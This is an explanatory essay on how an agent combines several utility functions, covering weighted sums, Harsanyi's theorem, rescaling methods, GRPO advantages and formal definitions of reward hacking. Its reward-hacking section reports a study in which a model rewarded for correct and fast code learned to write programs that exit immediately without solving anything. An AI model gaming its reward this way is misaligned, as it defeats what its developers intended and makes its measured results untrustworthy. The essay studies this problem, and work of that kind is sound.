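# How an agent combines several utility functions: weighting rules, exploitability and reward hacking

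## Why several utility functions cannot simply be added

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. An agent with a single utility function can therefore choose the option with the highest expected utility, but many agents have more than one function. A doctor weighs length of life against comfort, and a company that trains a language model may score its answers for correctness, format and safety at once. To choose one action, such an agent needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several functions into one score or one choice. Economists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed many such rules. An agent can add the functions with weights, rescale them first so that each has equal influence, favour whichever function has the lowest score, lower an option's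 score when estimates of its value disagree, give one function priority, or keep the functions separate.

Utility functions have no common unit, so a plain sum of two depends on their relative scale, which neither function determines. There is still a serious argument for adding them, based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955.

### The arbitrary unit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has probability 0.6. With the umbrella the walker stays dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Without it the walker gets wet if it rains, worth 0, and otherwise walks dry and unburdened, worth 10. The expected utility of an act weights each outcome's utility by its probability given that act:

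EU(act) = Σ P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

Carrying the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it behind scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it.

If the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same but the numbers change to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for unburdened, carrying the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A utility function therefore holds more information than a ranking, because the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes also matter. Being encumbered was halfway between the worst outcome and the best in the original numbers, but it is only a third of the way up in the new ones.

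The unit and zero point of a utility function carry no information. Multiplying all the original utilities by ten means the walker compares 50 with 40, and adding 7 to them instead means the walker compares 12 with 11. Replacing U with xU + y, where x is positive, leaves every choice unchanged, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which room is warmer.

When two utility functions are added, adding a constant to one of them is still harmless, because it raises every option's total by the same amount. But multiplying one of them by ten can change which option has the highest total. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, make this point about policies, which are complete rules for what an agent does in each situation. Doubling one person's reward function may change which policy is best for the sum, even though that person's own best policy stays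 the same. Even perfect observation of the person's behaviour could not distinguish the original function from the doubled one, because both produce the same behaviour.

This problem arises in machine learning, where developers often train a system to raise several scores, called rewards, at once. *SAW* (2026), a paper on training language models with more than one reward, includes a task in which the model learns to call software tools. The format reward is 0 or 1, and the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3. The baseline method adds them with equal weights, so correctness can change the total by up to 6 points and format by only 1. That may be the right balance, but choosing equal weights doesn't show that it is.

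### Four plans and two functions

A small example makes the size of the effect visible. An agent must pick one of four plans and has two utility functions.

| Plan | First function | Second function | Raw sum | Rescaled pair | Rescaled sum | Lower score of rescaled pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 5 | 65 | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 48 | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
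| D | 0 | 10 | 10 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 |

Plan A has the highest raw sum, even though it is the worst plan on the second function. That function has a range of only 10 points, compared with 100 for the other, so it has little effect on the sum. Multiplying it by ten would not change the choices of an agent with only that function, but it changes the totals to 100, 110, 120 and 100, which puts C first. Multiplying it by thirty instead puts D first.

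One repair is to normalise the functions, which means rescaling them to a common standard before combining them. If both functions run from 0 to 1, as in the table, the equal-weight sum picks C, though other standards can lead to a different choice. Maximin picks the option whose lowest score is highest, which here is B, the only plan that scores at least 0.5 on both functions.

Maximin also depends on how the functions are scaled. On the raw numbers it picks C, whose lower score is 8. If 50 is added to every score on the second function, maximin picks B instead, though the addition does not change which option has the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states that a sum needs units that are comparable across functions, and maximin needs comparable levels. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that without either kind of comparability, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility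 theorem holds even when each person's utility function measures the gaps between options. For three or more options, no rule can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only the scores for that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

Some comparisons need no common scale. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every function and better on one, and these plans form the Pareto boundary. On a chart with the first function on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, A is at the bottom right and D at the top left, with B and C between them. Each step from A through B and C to D lowers the first function and raises the second, so all four plans lie on the boundary. A fifth plan at (0.3, 0.7) would not, because C scores higher on both functions. The test compares each function's values only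 with one another, so rescaling a function cannot move a plan on or off the boundary. For the same reason, the test cannot help the agent choose among A, B, C and D.

Plan B, however, lies just under the straight line from A to C. A gamble with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C has expected scores of 0.6 and about 0.53, which equals B on the first function and beats it on the second. So B belongs to the boundary only if the agent must choose one of the four plans and cannot randomize among them.

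### Where the functions come from

How much the missing unit hurts, and what would count as a good fix, depends on why the agent has several functions.

Sometimes only one of the candidate utility functions is the true objective and the agent does not know which, like a person unsure which of two moral theories is right. An agent with 70% confidence in U and 30% in V can use these probabilities as weights and maximise 0.7U + 0.3V only if the unit of U is fixed relative to the unit of V. The probabilities do not fix the relative units, and without them the sum has no definite meaning.

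In other cases, all the objectives are real. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward slightly lowered performance, but the company kept it because people find the output more readable. No further evidence will show that readability or accuracy is the one true goal, so somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

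An agent may also serve several people. Economists have long doubted that utilities can be compared between people, and the doubt is hard to answer if utility only measures preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens assuming that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10 to assuming that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. People, unlike moral theories, can also misstate what they want.

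Finally, the functions may be imperfect estimates of one reward. Developers often train several reward models, which are networks that learn to predict how good a response is, and combine their scores. Because these models all estimate the same quantity, differences in units matter less, and disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because such ensembles share systematic errors, as Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Reward Hacking*.

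The same data can fall under more than one of these descriptions. Alamdari and colleagues treat differences between people's reward functions as real differences in values, and contrast this with earlier work that treats the functions as noisy copies of a single correct one. Averaging the functions is sensible if the differences are noise, but it overrides people's values if the people actually disagree.

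### Three ways to exploit a rule

A rule for combining utility functions can pick sensible plans and still be exploited by outsiders who offer trades, by people who misreport one of the functions, or through the agent's own training.

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap around the circle, and after three swaps it holds what it started with, minus three fees. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. More generally, the LessWrong entry on the term *utility function* says that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent utility function must be using a dominated strategy, one that some alternative beats. A sum with fixed weights is itself a utility function, so an agent that maximises it cannot be exploited this way, even with badly chosen weights. If a rule does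 not reduce to a single utility function, its resistance to exploitation has to be shown separately.

Misreporting means stating a false utility function to get a better result under the true one. In the four-plan example, the holder of the second function can change the plan with the highest raw sum from A to D by multiplying every number in that function by thirty. This may not be a lie, since the new numbers describe the same preferences. Rescaling to a range of 0 to 1 prevents this, but not all misreporting. If the holder of the first function claims that C is worth nothing, the rescaled total for C falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the choice shifts to B, which that person actually prefers to C.

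Even without an opponent, training tends to find the easiest way to raise the score, because it searches for behaviour that scores well. Li and colleagues rewarded a model both for correct programs and for fast ones, and in some runs it learned to write programs that exit immediately without solving anything.

### How training compares responses

In reinforcement learning, a language model counts as a policy: for each prompt it gives a probability to every possible response. Training samples some responses, scores them, and adjusts the model so that the high-scoring ones become more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. "High" needs a point of comparison. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to supply one, typically about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops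 that network and compares responses with each other. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Limits on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference model keep training stable. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, and for reasoning problems it summed an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weights.

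If the four plans are four responses to one prompt and the reward is the raw sum, A has an advantage of about +1.4 and C about −0.2, so training moves the model towards A. With the rescaled sum, C has +1.5 and A has −0.9, so training moves it towards C. GRPO standardises the total, so multiplying the whole sum by ten does not change the advantages. But it standardises after the addition, so the relative units of the parts still affect the advantages. *GDPO* (2026) shows that standardising the total also discards information, because a pair of responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair with 0 and 2.

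### When a reward is hackable

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the outcome that the designers really wanted gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a test. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

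J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it never strictly reverses a true ranking, even though it omits the kitchen.

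Such safe simplifications depend on limits to the available policies. In the example, the robot either cleans a room or does not. Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies can mix actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or ranks them all equally. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. Expected reward is linear in those frequencies, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase. If two functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other, and a rich enough set of policies allows that change. For finite sets of policies, an informative unhackable proxy exists, given a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

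Two different weightings of the same functions generally point in different directions, so a sum with slightly wrong weights is a hackable proxy for the sum with the right ones, even if every function in it is accurate. If the rescaled sum captures what the designers want in the four-plan example, the raw sum fails the test because it ranks A above C.

Skalse and colleagues call the test "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Training may never reach the two policies that expose a reversal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes a narrower definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy. Under this definition, hacking occurs only when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

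## Maximise a weighted sum

The simplest aggregation rule multiplies each utility function by a fixed weight and adds the results. With two functions U and V, the agent picks the option with the highest expected value of

wU + (1 − w)V

where w lies between 0 and 1. The rule is easy to compute, which explains much of its popularity, but the best argument for it is Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi derived the weighted sum from premises that don't mention adding at all.

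### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them for the good of individual people, but they make sense for any set of utility functions:

1. Each function ranks gambles in line with the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The aggregate ranking obeys the same axioms.
3. If every function rates one gamble at least as high as another, so does the aggregate. If, in addition, some function rates it strictly higher, so does the aggregate.

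The axioms require a ranking that is complete and consistent, in which a small enough chance of any option, however good or bad, can be outweighed. They also require independence: if one gamble is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both doesn't change which is better. The third premise is a Pareto condition that applies to gambles before their outcomes are known. These premises imply that the aggregate ranks gambles by a weighted sum of the functions, with positive weights.

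Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this with gambles over fruit, and their method also works on the four plans. On scales from 0 to 1, A scores (1, 0), B (0.6, 0.5), C (0.4, 0.8) and D (0, 1). Add an outcome N that scores (0, 0), and set the aggregate's scale so that N is worth 0. Now compare two gambles:

- B with probability 0.5, otherwise N.
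- A with probability 0.3, D with probability 0.25, otherwise N.

Both gambles have an expected score of 0.3 on the first function and 0.25 on the second. Neither function favours either gamble, so by the third premise the aggregate must rate them equally. Since the aggregate also obeys expected utility theory, half the worth of B equals 0.3 times the worth of A plus 0.25 times the worth of D. Doubling both sides gives

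worth of B = 0.6 × worth of A + 0.5 × worth of D

which is a weighted sum of B's two scores. The same steps work for any other plan, with the same two weights. The linearity comes from the arithmetic of probabilities, which expected utility theory builds into every ranking that obeys it.

Harsanyi's theorem is not in doubt, but his own proof of it was faulty. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) mentions a mistake in the proof and supplies a self-contained replacement. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point to an unstated assumption, that one person's outcomes can be freely recombined with another's. Later proofs don't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique.

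In practice, an agent that uses any other rule must break one of the premises. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an AI that serves all of humanity, uses this to argue against adding a term for equality, because the AI would then risk making a choice that everyone opposes. For example, suppose an agent choosing among the four plans cares about balance, so it values each outcome by its lower score and averages these values by probability. A gamble with a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C has expected scores of 0.61 and 0.52, which beats B on both functions. But the agent values the gamble at 0.35 × 0 + 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 and B at 0.5, so it picks B.

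The agent could instead apply its concern for balance to the expected scores. It then prefers the gamble to B, in line with both functions, but it breaks the independence axiom. The lower of the two scores is 0 for both A and D, while a coin flip between them has expected scores of 0.5 and 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip to both of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximiser does. Some philosophers and economists think a fair coin flip is better than either result, and they reject independence for the aggregate. Others reject the Pareto condition for gambles and keep it only for outcomes that are certain. Both positions are coherent, though each rejects a premise that looks modest.

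Another argument for using the same weights everywhere is that an agent whose weights vary between decisions can miss trades that would improve both functions. Suppose it declines to give up 1 point of U for 3 points of V in one decision, and declines to give up 2 points of V for 2 points of U in another. Taking both trades would have left it 1 point better off on each function. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves a version of this for several agents who each contribute to everyone's goals. If their contributions simply add up and the boundaries of what each can achieve are smooth, agents who maximise different weighted sums miss some improvement that would benefit all of them.

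### What the theorem leaves open

The premises don't determine the weights. In the proof, the weights are what A and D are worth on the aggregate's scale, and the agent can set them to any positive numbers. An agent that gives the first function a thousand times the weight of the second satisfies the theorem as well as one that weights them equally.

Treutlein accepts the theorem but thinks that agents should choose their compromise directly, by bargaining, and work out the weights afterwards. Suitable weights always exist for a compromise on the Pareto boundary when the agents can use gambles, so the instruction to "maximise a weighted sum" does not determine which of these compromises to choose. With many functions, it can constrain the choice even less. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* notes that if individual preferences are diverse enough, every expected-utility ranking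 of the options matches some linear combination of them. However, some of the weights may have to be negative, which the Pareto condition stated above rules out.

Harsanyi took the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest total well-being. Utilitarianism needs equal weights, and deriving them takes another premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, which says that an outcome gets neither better nor worse when two people swap their levels of well-being. This assumes that one person's level can be compared with another's. The principle also has no obvious counterpart when the functions measure accuracy and readability, because it is unclear what it would mean for the two to swap levels.

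The economist Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection. The utilities in the theorem represent choices between gambles, and Sen saw no reason to think that they measure well-being. On this view, Harsanyi's theorem is about how to represent rankings and has little ethical content. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.5, while a pair with 10 and 0 has about 3.2. The sum of utilities favours the equal outcome, although total well-being is 10 in both. Harsanyi's premises hold in this example, but utilitarianism is false because the ranking does not follow total well-being.

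Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept Sen's point but still find the theorem important, because it links attitudes toward inequality with attitudes toward risk. If it is better for a person to have 5 units for certain than a coin flip between 10 and 0, then it is also better for two people to have 5 each than for one to have 10 and the other nothing. Completing the case for utilitarianism would require showing that people should be neutral about risks to their well-being, which at first sight is implausible.

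Greaves goes further in defending Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. In her view, Harsanyi offered a way to settle it, and he couldn't have confused utility with an earlier, precise quantity because there wasn't one. She concedes that the theorem supports only a weighted version of utilitarianism.

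Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen with a proof. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up well-being, and assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. If the individuals are diverse enough, the well-being numbers must then be utilities of the kind that represent choices between gambles, and anyone else who satisfies the conditions must maximise some weighted sum of the same numbers. The proof depends mostly on the assumption about gambles, which the square-root example does not satisfy and which a utilitarian worried about risk might reject.

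Sen's objection is much weaker for an agent that combines its own utility functions, because those functions represent preferences between gambles by definition. The objection applies again when developers add up scores that nobody derived from such preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models for users who disagree, cites Harsanyi to justify maximising the sum of users' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem needs utilities over gambles, but the paper's utilities cover only outcomes that are certain, as acknowledged in a footnote. The difference matters because squaring a positive score leaves its ranking of responses unchanged but can change which response has the highest sum.

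### Uncertainty about one true objective

An agent that is unsure which function is correct arrives at a weighted sum by a shorter route. It can treat the question "which function is the true one?" like the question of whether it will rain. If U is true with probability p and V otherwise, and the two have a common unit, the expected utility of an option is

p × U + (1 − p) × V

The agent again maximises a weighted sum, this time with the probabilities as weights. If the units differ, each weight is a probability multiplied by an exchange rate. Suppose the agent is 70% confident in U and 30% confident in V, but one point of V matters three times as much as one point of U. It should then maximise 0.7U + 0.9V, which gives the less probable function the larger weight.

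Harsanyi compared the two cases. A rational person who lacks objective probabilities still has to act as if assigning some, and a person who aggregates utilities has to act as if comparing them, even without the facts to compare them objectively. An important difference is that evidence can change p but cannot determine the weights when all the objectives are real.

### The geometry of weights

The table below applies several weights to the four plans' 0-to-1 utilities, with w on the first function and 1 − w on the second.

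| Plan | Scores | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 4/7 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.571 | 0.70 |
| B | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.557 | 0.57 |
| C | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.571 | 0.52 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.429 | 0.30 |

Moving from D to C gains 0.4 on the first function and loses 0.2 on the second, which raises the weighted sum if 0.4w is more than 0.2(1 − w), that is, if w is above 1/3. Moving from C to A gains 0.6 and loses 0.8, which raises the sum if w is above 4/7. So D has the highest sum when w is below 1/3, C when it is between 1/3 and 4/7, and A when it is above 4/7.

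No weight selects B, because B beats C only if w is above 0.6 and beats A only if w is below 5/9 (about 0.56). On a chart with one function on each axis, points with equal weighted totals form a straight line whose slope depends on w. As this line moves outward, the last plan it touches has the highest total. Depending on w, that plan can be D, C or A, but never B, because B lies slightly below the straight line between C and A.

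The gamble that outdoes B, a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of C, fills the dent. When gambles count as options, the set of achievable expected scores has no dents, and Treutlein uses the standard result that every point on the Pareto boundary of such a set maximises some weighted sum. For this gamble the weight is 4/7. But at that weight A, C and every gamble between them have the same total, so the weighted sum gives the agent no reason to choose this gamble over the others.

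A small change in the weight near 4/7 also has a large effect. At w = 0.57 the agent picks C, and at w = 0.573 it picks A, so the second function's score drops from 0.8 to 0. This happens wherever the boundary is flat.

In the extreme case, Alice and Bob share a cake, and each person's utility equals the fraction they get. Every division has the same unweighted total, so the boundary is one straight line. If Alice's weight is 0.501, the weighted sum is highest when she gets the whole cake, but if her weight is 0.499, Bob gets it all. If her weight is exactly 0.5, the agent is indifferent between all divisions, and any tiny side benefit can determine the choice.

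When the boundary is curved, a small error in the weights has much less effect on the split. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, the weighted sum is highest when Alice's share is w² ÷ (w² + (1 − w)²). A weight of 0.501 gives her 50.2% of the cake, and a weight of 0.6 gives her 69%. This tolerance for error matters because developers rarely know the right weights to three decimal places.

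Part of the reason the all-or-nothing cake looks unfair may be that we fail to take linear utility seriously. Most people value the first slice more than the eighth. Someone with linear utility would be just as happy with a 50% chance of a whole cake as with half a cake for certain, and could do better by agreeing to extreme divisions in advance. Suppose that each day a bag of flour makes either two cakes of one person's favourite kind or one of the other's, and that each person's favourite is equally likely to be the one that takes less flour. Splitting the flour evenly gives each person an average of 0.75 cakes a day. Giving all of it to the person whose favourite takes less flour that day gives each an average of 1.

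The person who gets nothing today has a reason to back out of the agreement. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* describes a case with higher stakes. One agent wants 90% of the universe made into paperclips, another wants 90% made into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Both would gain from a joint AI that flips a fair coin between the two outcomes, but neither would accept an AI that is certain to make the other's product. However, an AI that strictly prefers the coin flip to both certain outcomes violates the expected-utility axioms. The agents could instead flip the coin first and then build an AI that serves only the winner. The commenter grants that this works but finds it unsatisfying, because the agents have to find the compromise themselves and the finished AI has only the winner's preferences.

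### A robot that is 50.1% sure

Flat boundaries are just as awkward for an agent that is unsure of its objective. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a robot that can stay where it is or move one square left or right each turn. One candidate reward function gives it 1 point for each turn on the left square, and the other does the same for the right square. Neither gives points for the square between them. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the first function being correct and 49.9% to the second, and it will never find out which is.

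Staying on the left has an expected reward of 0.501 per turn, compared with 0.499 on the right, so the best policy is to go left and stay there forever. A difference of 0.002 per turn is enough to make the agent ignore the second function. This looks like the single-minded behaviour that people fear from a badly specified reward.

Armstrong argues that committing to the likelier utility function isn't a failure. Someone who cares only about the right square, and has to approve the robot's policy before learning the probabilities, should prefer a robot that commits. Either function is equally likely to be the likelier one, so this robot has an even chance of spending all its time on the right, for an expected 0.5 points per turn. A robot that keeps walking back and forth spends half its turns on the worthless middle square and only a quarter on the right, for 0.25 points. Someone who cares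 only about the left square should prefer the committed robot for the same reason. The right square's advocate has grounds for complaint only after seeing the probabilities.

A robot that spent the first half of its life on the left and the second half on the right would do almost as well, because it would lose only one turn in the middle. So the example supports the claim that committing to one side is acceptable, but not the claim that sharing is always wasteful.

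The defence also depends on several features of the example, the first being that the two functions never reward the same square. In that case, maximising the likelier function and maximising the average lead to the same choice. With the four plans, they lead to different choices. An agent that is 51% confident in the first function would choose A if it considered only the likelier function, but C if it maximised the weighted sum.

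The advocates' approval depends on each function having an equal chance of being ranked first. Armstrong doubts that this holds for real learning systems. What people want is complicated, and a system that favours simple explanations will tend to give the true function less probability than simpler alternatives. If the true function were ranked first only one time in ten, its advocate would expect 0.1 points per turn from the robot's policy and should refuse it. If the true function isn't among the candidates, no weighting of the others can be relied on to replace it.

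The two squares are also equally easy to reach. If the true function is hard to raise and a false one is easy, an agent that maximises the average will put its effort into the easy one. With many candidates, some are likely to be both easy to raise and not too improbable, or to reach enormous values in strange situations. The agent will put most of its effort into these. Normalising the functions first largely removes this problem, but every normalisation method introduces its own distortions.

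Finally, the original robot's rewards don't diminish with repetition. Armstrong considers a variant in which a turn on a square earns 1 ÷ (log n + 1) points, where n is the number of turns already spent there. After 1,000 turns on the left, another one is worth about 0.13 points if the first function is correct, or 0.06 in expectation. An early turn on the right is worth far more. If the robot also discounts future rewards, its best policy is to keep returning to both squares forever, whatever nonzero probabilities it assigns to the two functions. Armstrong suspects that the lack of diminishing returns explains much of the unease about the original robot. People think a balance of friendship and fun is better than twice as much friendship and no fun, but they describe the problem with linear rewards, which imply that the two are equally good.

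Compromise options can have a similar effect. Suppose Armstrong's robot can also reach a square worth 0.7 points under the first function and 0.5 under the second, and another with those numbers reversed. The first square has an expected reward of about 0.6, more than the 0.501 available on the left, so the robot goes there and earns points under both functions. If the extra squares are instead worth 1.5 points under one function and −0.1 under the other, the robot picks the one worth 1.5 under the first function and does harm by the standard of the second.

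In practice, the most important assumption is that the robot never finds out which function is correct. If it could spend ten turns asking someone and get a reliable answer, it would earn about 990 points over 1,000 turns instead of 501. An agent that can learn more should therefore not average the functions once and keep maximising the result. It can still weight the functions by probability if it calculates the expected utility of whole policies, including the policy of asking first, because it will then find that asking is better.

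### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), the reinforcement learning researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward (a single number) could account for intelligence in general. They accepted that an agent may have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton had earlier told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

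Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, reply that a weighted sum restricts which policies an agent can find. In some environments, no set of weights leads to a particular policy, such as Plan B, even though it may be the best compromise. They would rather give the agent a vector reward, with a separate number for each objective, so that it learns how each action affects each objective. An agent trained on a fixed sum has to learn a new policy when people's priorities change, while an agent trained on a vector reward can prepare policies for many priorities in advance. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also report that in their experiments on avoiding side effects, a single-objective agent was sometimes much harder to tune for safe behaviour than a multi-objective one, because small changes in the weights could have large and irregular effects. They acknowledge that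 multi-objective methods generally need more computation.

Gambles answer part of this objection. If all that matters is the expected score on each objective, the gamble between A and C is better than B, so an agent that can randomise loses nothing by ignoring the dents in the boundary. Somebody still has to choose the randomised policy, because it has the same weighted sum as A and C.

The answer fails when each result matters. Suppose the second function measures safety and the user needs at least 0.5 on both functions every time. B always meets this standard, but the gamble never does, because A scores 0 on the second function and C scores only 0.4 on the first. A supporter of weighted sums can reply that the two scores are not this user's utility functions. The user's real utility is high if both scores reach 0.5 and low otherwise, and an agent that maximises this single function will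 choose B.

So a single number can represent the user's preferences, but it is no longer a weighted sum of the original scores, and it may be hard to learn from. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley discuss an agent that must maximise one objective while reaching a threshold on another. The running total for the second objective may pass the threshold and later fall below it, so the designer cannot calculate the correct reward until the task is over. The agent then gets zero reward until the last step, and has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the final score.

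## Rescale the functions so that each has an equal say

Weights in a sum of utility functions mean little until someone has fixed the functions' scales. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong imagines a person with 99% confidence in average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, and 1% in total utilitarianism, which ranks them by the sum. In an otherwise empty universe, this person can create either one individual with 2 units of well-being or a thousand individuals with 1 unit each. If both theories measure utility in units of well-being, the single individual scores 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 = 2 and the crowd scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. The person therefore creates the crowd, because of a theory they almost certainly reject.

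Comparing average and total utilitarianism in units of well-being isn't neutral, because it amounts to assuming that the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that someone could instead assume agreement about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants. Average utilitarianism would then determine almost every real decision, even if the person had far more confidence in total utilitarianism.

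They propose choosing the scales by a principle of equal say, under which theories held with equal confidence should have equal influence over what the agent does. The principle is appealing partly because it protects against extreme theories. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the scales are instead set so that the two theories agree on the value of a life, this person should refuse to lie even to save billions of people.

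One objection to giving theories an equal say is that nobody can be unfair to a theory. If little is at stake according to some theory, perhaps it should rarely decide anything. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare. They think equal say clearly matters for an agent that has no facts about how the theories compare, or that wants to stop very improbable theories from dominating. The objection is weaker when the functions belong to different people, because an agent can treat people unfairly.

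### Five ways to rescale

The methods below all divide a utility function U by some measure of how much is at stake. The agent then adds the rescaled functions, weighting each by its probability if it is unsure which one is right. Max U and min U are the highest and lowest scores among the options, and mean U is the average score.

- Min-max: U ÷ (max U − min U). Equal say means an equal gap between the best option and the worst.
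- Mean-max: U ÷ (max U − mean U). Equal say means an equal gap between the best option and a random one.
- Variance: U ÷ √(average of (U − mean U)²). Equal say means an equal standard deviation, and so an equal variance.
- Mean difference: U ÷ (average of |U(a) − U(b)|), where a and b are options drawn at random. Equal say means an equal typical gap between two options.
- Random dictator: U ÷ (max U − U(d)), where d means picking one of the functions at random, according to its probability, and doing whatever is best for that function. Equal say means an equal gap between getting one's way and leaving the matter to this lottery.

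A function that gives every option the same score has a divisor of zero under all five methods. The agent can leave that function out because it favours no option.

Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets most of these divisors as the utility that an agent with only the function U would give up elsewhere to control the decision. The min-max divisor is the most it would give up to take over from an enemy who minimises U, and the mean-max divisor is the most it would give up to take over from a process that chooses at random. The mean-difference divisor is what it would give up, on average, to swap the worse of two random options for the better one. Variance can't be interpreted this way because it depends on squared utilities.

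Armstrong notes that every method of rescaling each function separately gives the same recommendation if two functions are exact mirror images, meaning that relabelling the options turns one into the other. The recommendations differ when the functions have different shapes.

### A plan that nobody would choose

Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two functions, U and V, and has four plans. P scores (1, 0.8), Q scores (0.7, 1), R scores (0, 1) and S scores (0, 0). Only P and Q are serious candidates, since Q scores at least as high as R on both functions and S scores lowest on both.

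| Method | Divisor for U | Divisor for V | Total for P | Total for Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.70 | P |
| Variance | 0.438 | 0.412 | 4.22 | 4.02 | P |
| Mean difference | 0.463 | 0.400 | 4.16 | 4.01 | P |
| Mean-max | 0.575 | 0.300 | 4.41 | 4.55 | Q |

Moving from Q to P gains 0.3 on U and loses 0.2 on V, so Q beats P only if a method scales V more than 1.5 times as much as U. A random plan averages 0.7 on V, which leaves only 0.3 to gain, and 0.425 on U, which leaves 0.575. Mean-max therefore scales V 1.92 times as much as U and ranks Q above P.

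Suppose we add two exact copies of S. They give the agent no new options, but the averages fall to about 0.283 for U and 0.467 for V. The mean-max divisors become 0.717 and 0.533, so mean-max now stretches V only 1.34 times as much as U and switches to P. With one copy of S instead of two, P and Q tie exactly. An agent that uses mean-max can therefore change its choice because someone listed a useless plan three times.

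Rescaling by variance has the same weakness, though it takes more copies in this example. Adding seven copies of P, the winning plan, makes Q win instead. Duplicates don't affect min-max rescaling because they don't change the best and worst scores.

One answer, used by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is to weight each option by its prior probability, meaning the probability the agent gives it before seeing any evidence, instead of counting all options equally. Splitting an option into three copies would then split its probability three ways and leave the average unchanged. But the choice between P and Q would depend on the prior probabilities of plans the agent may never consider, and two agents with the same functions could reasonably have different priors.

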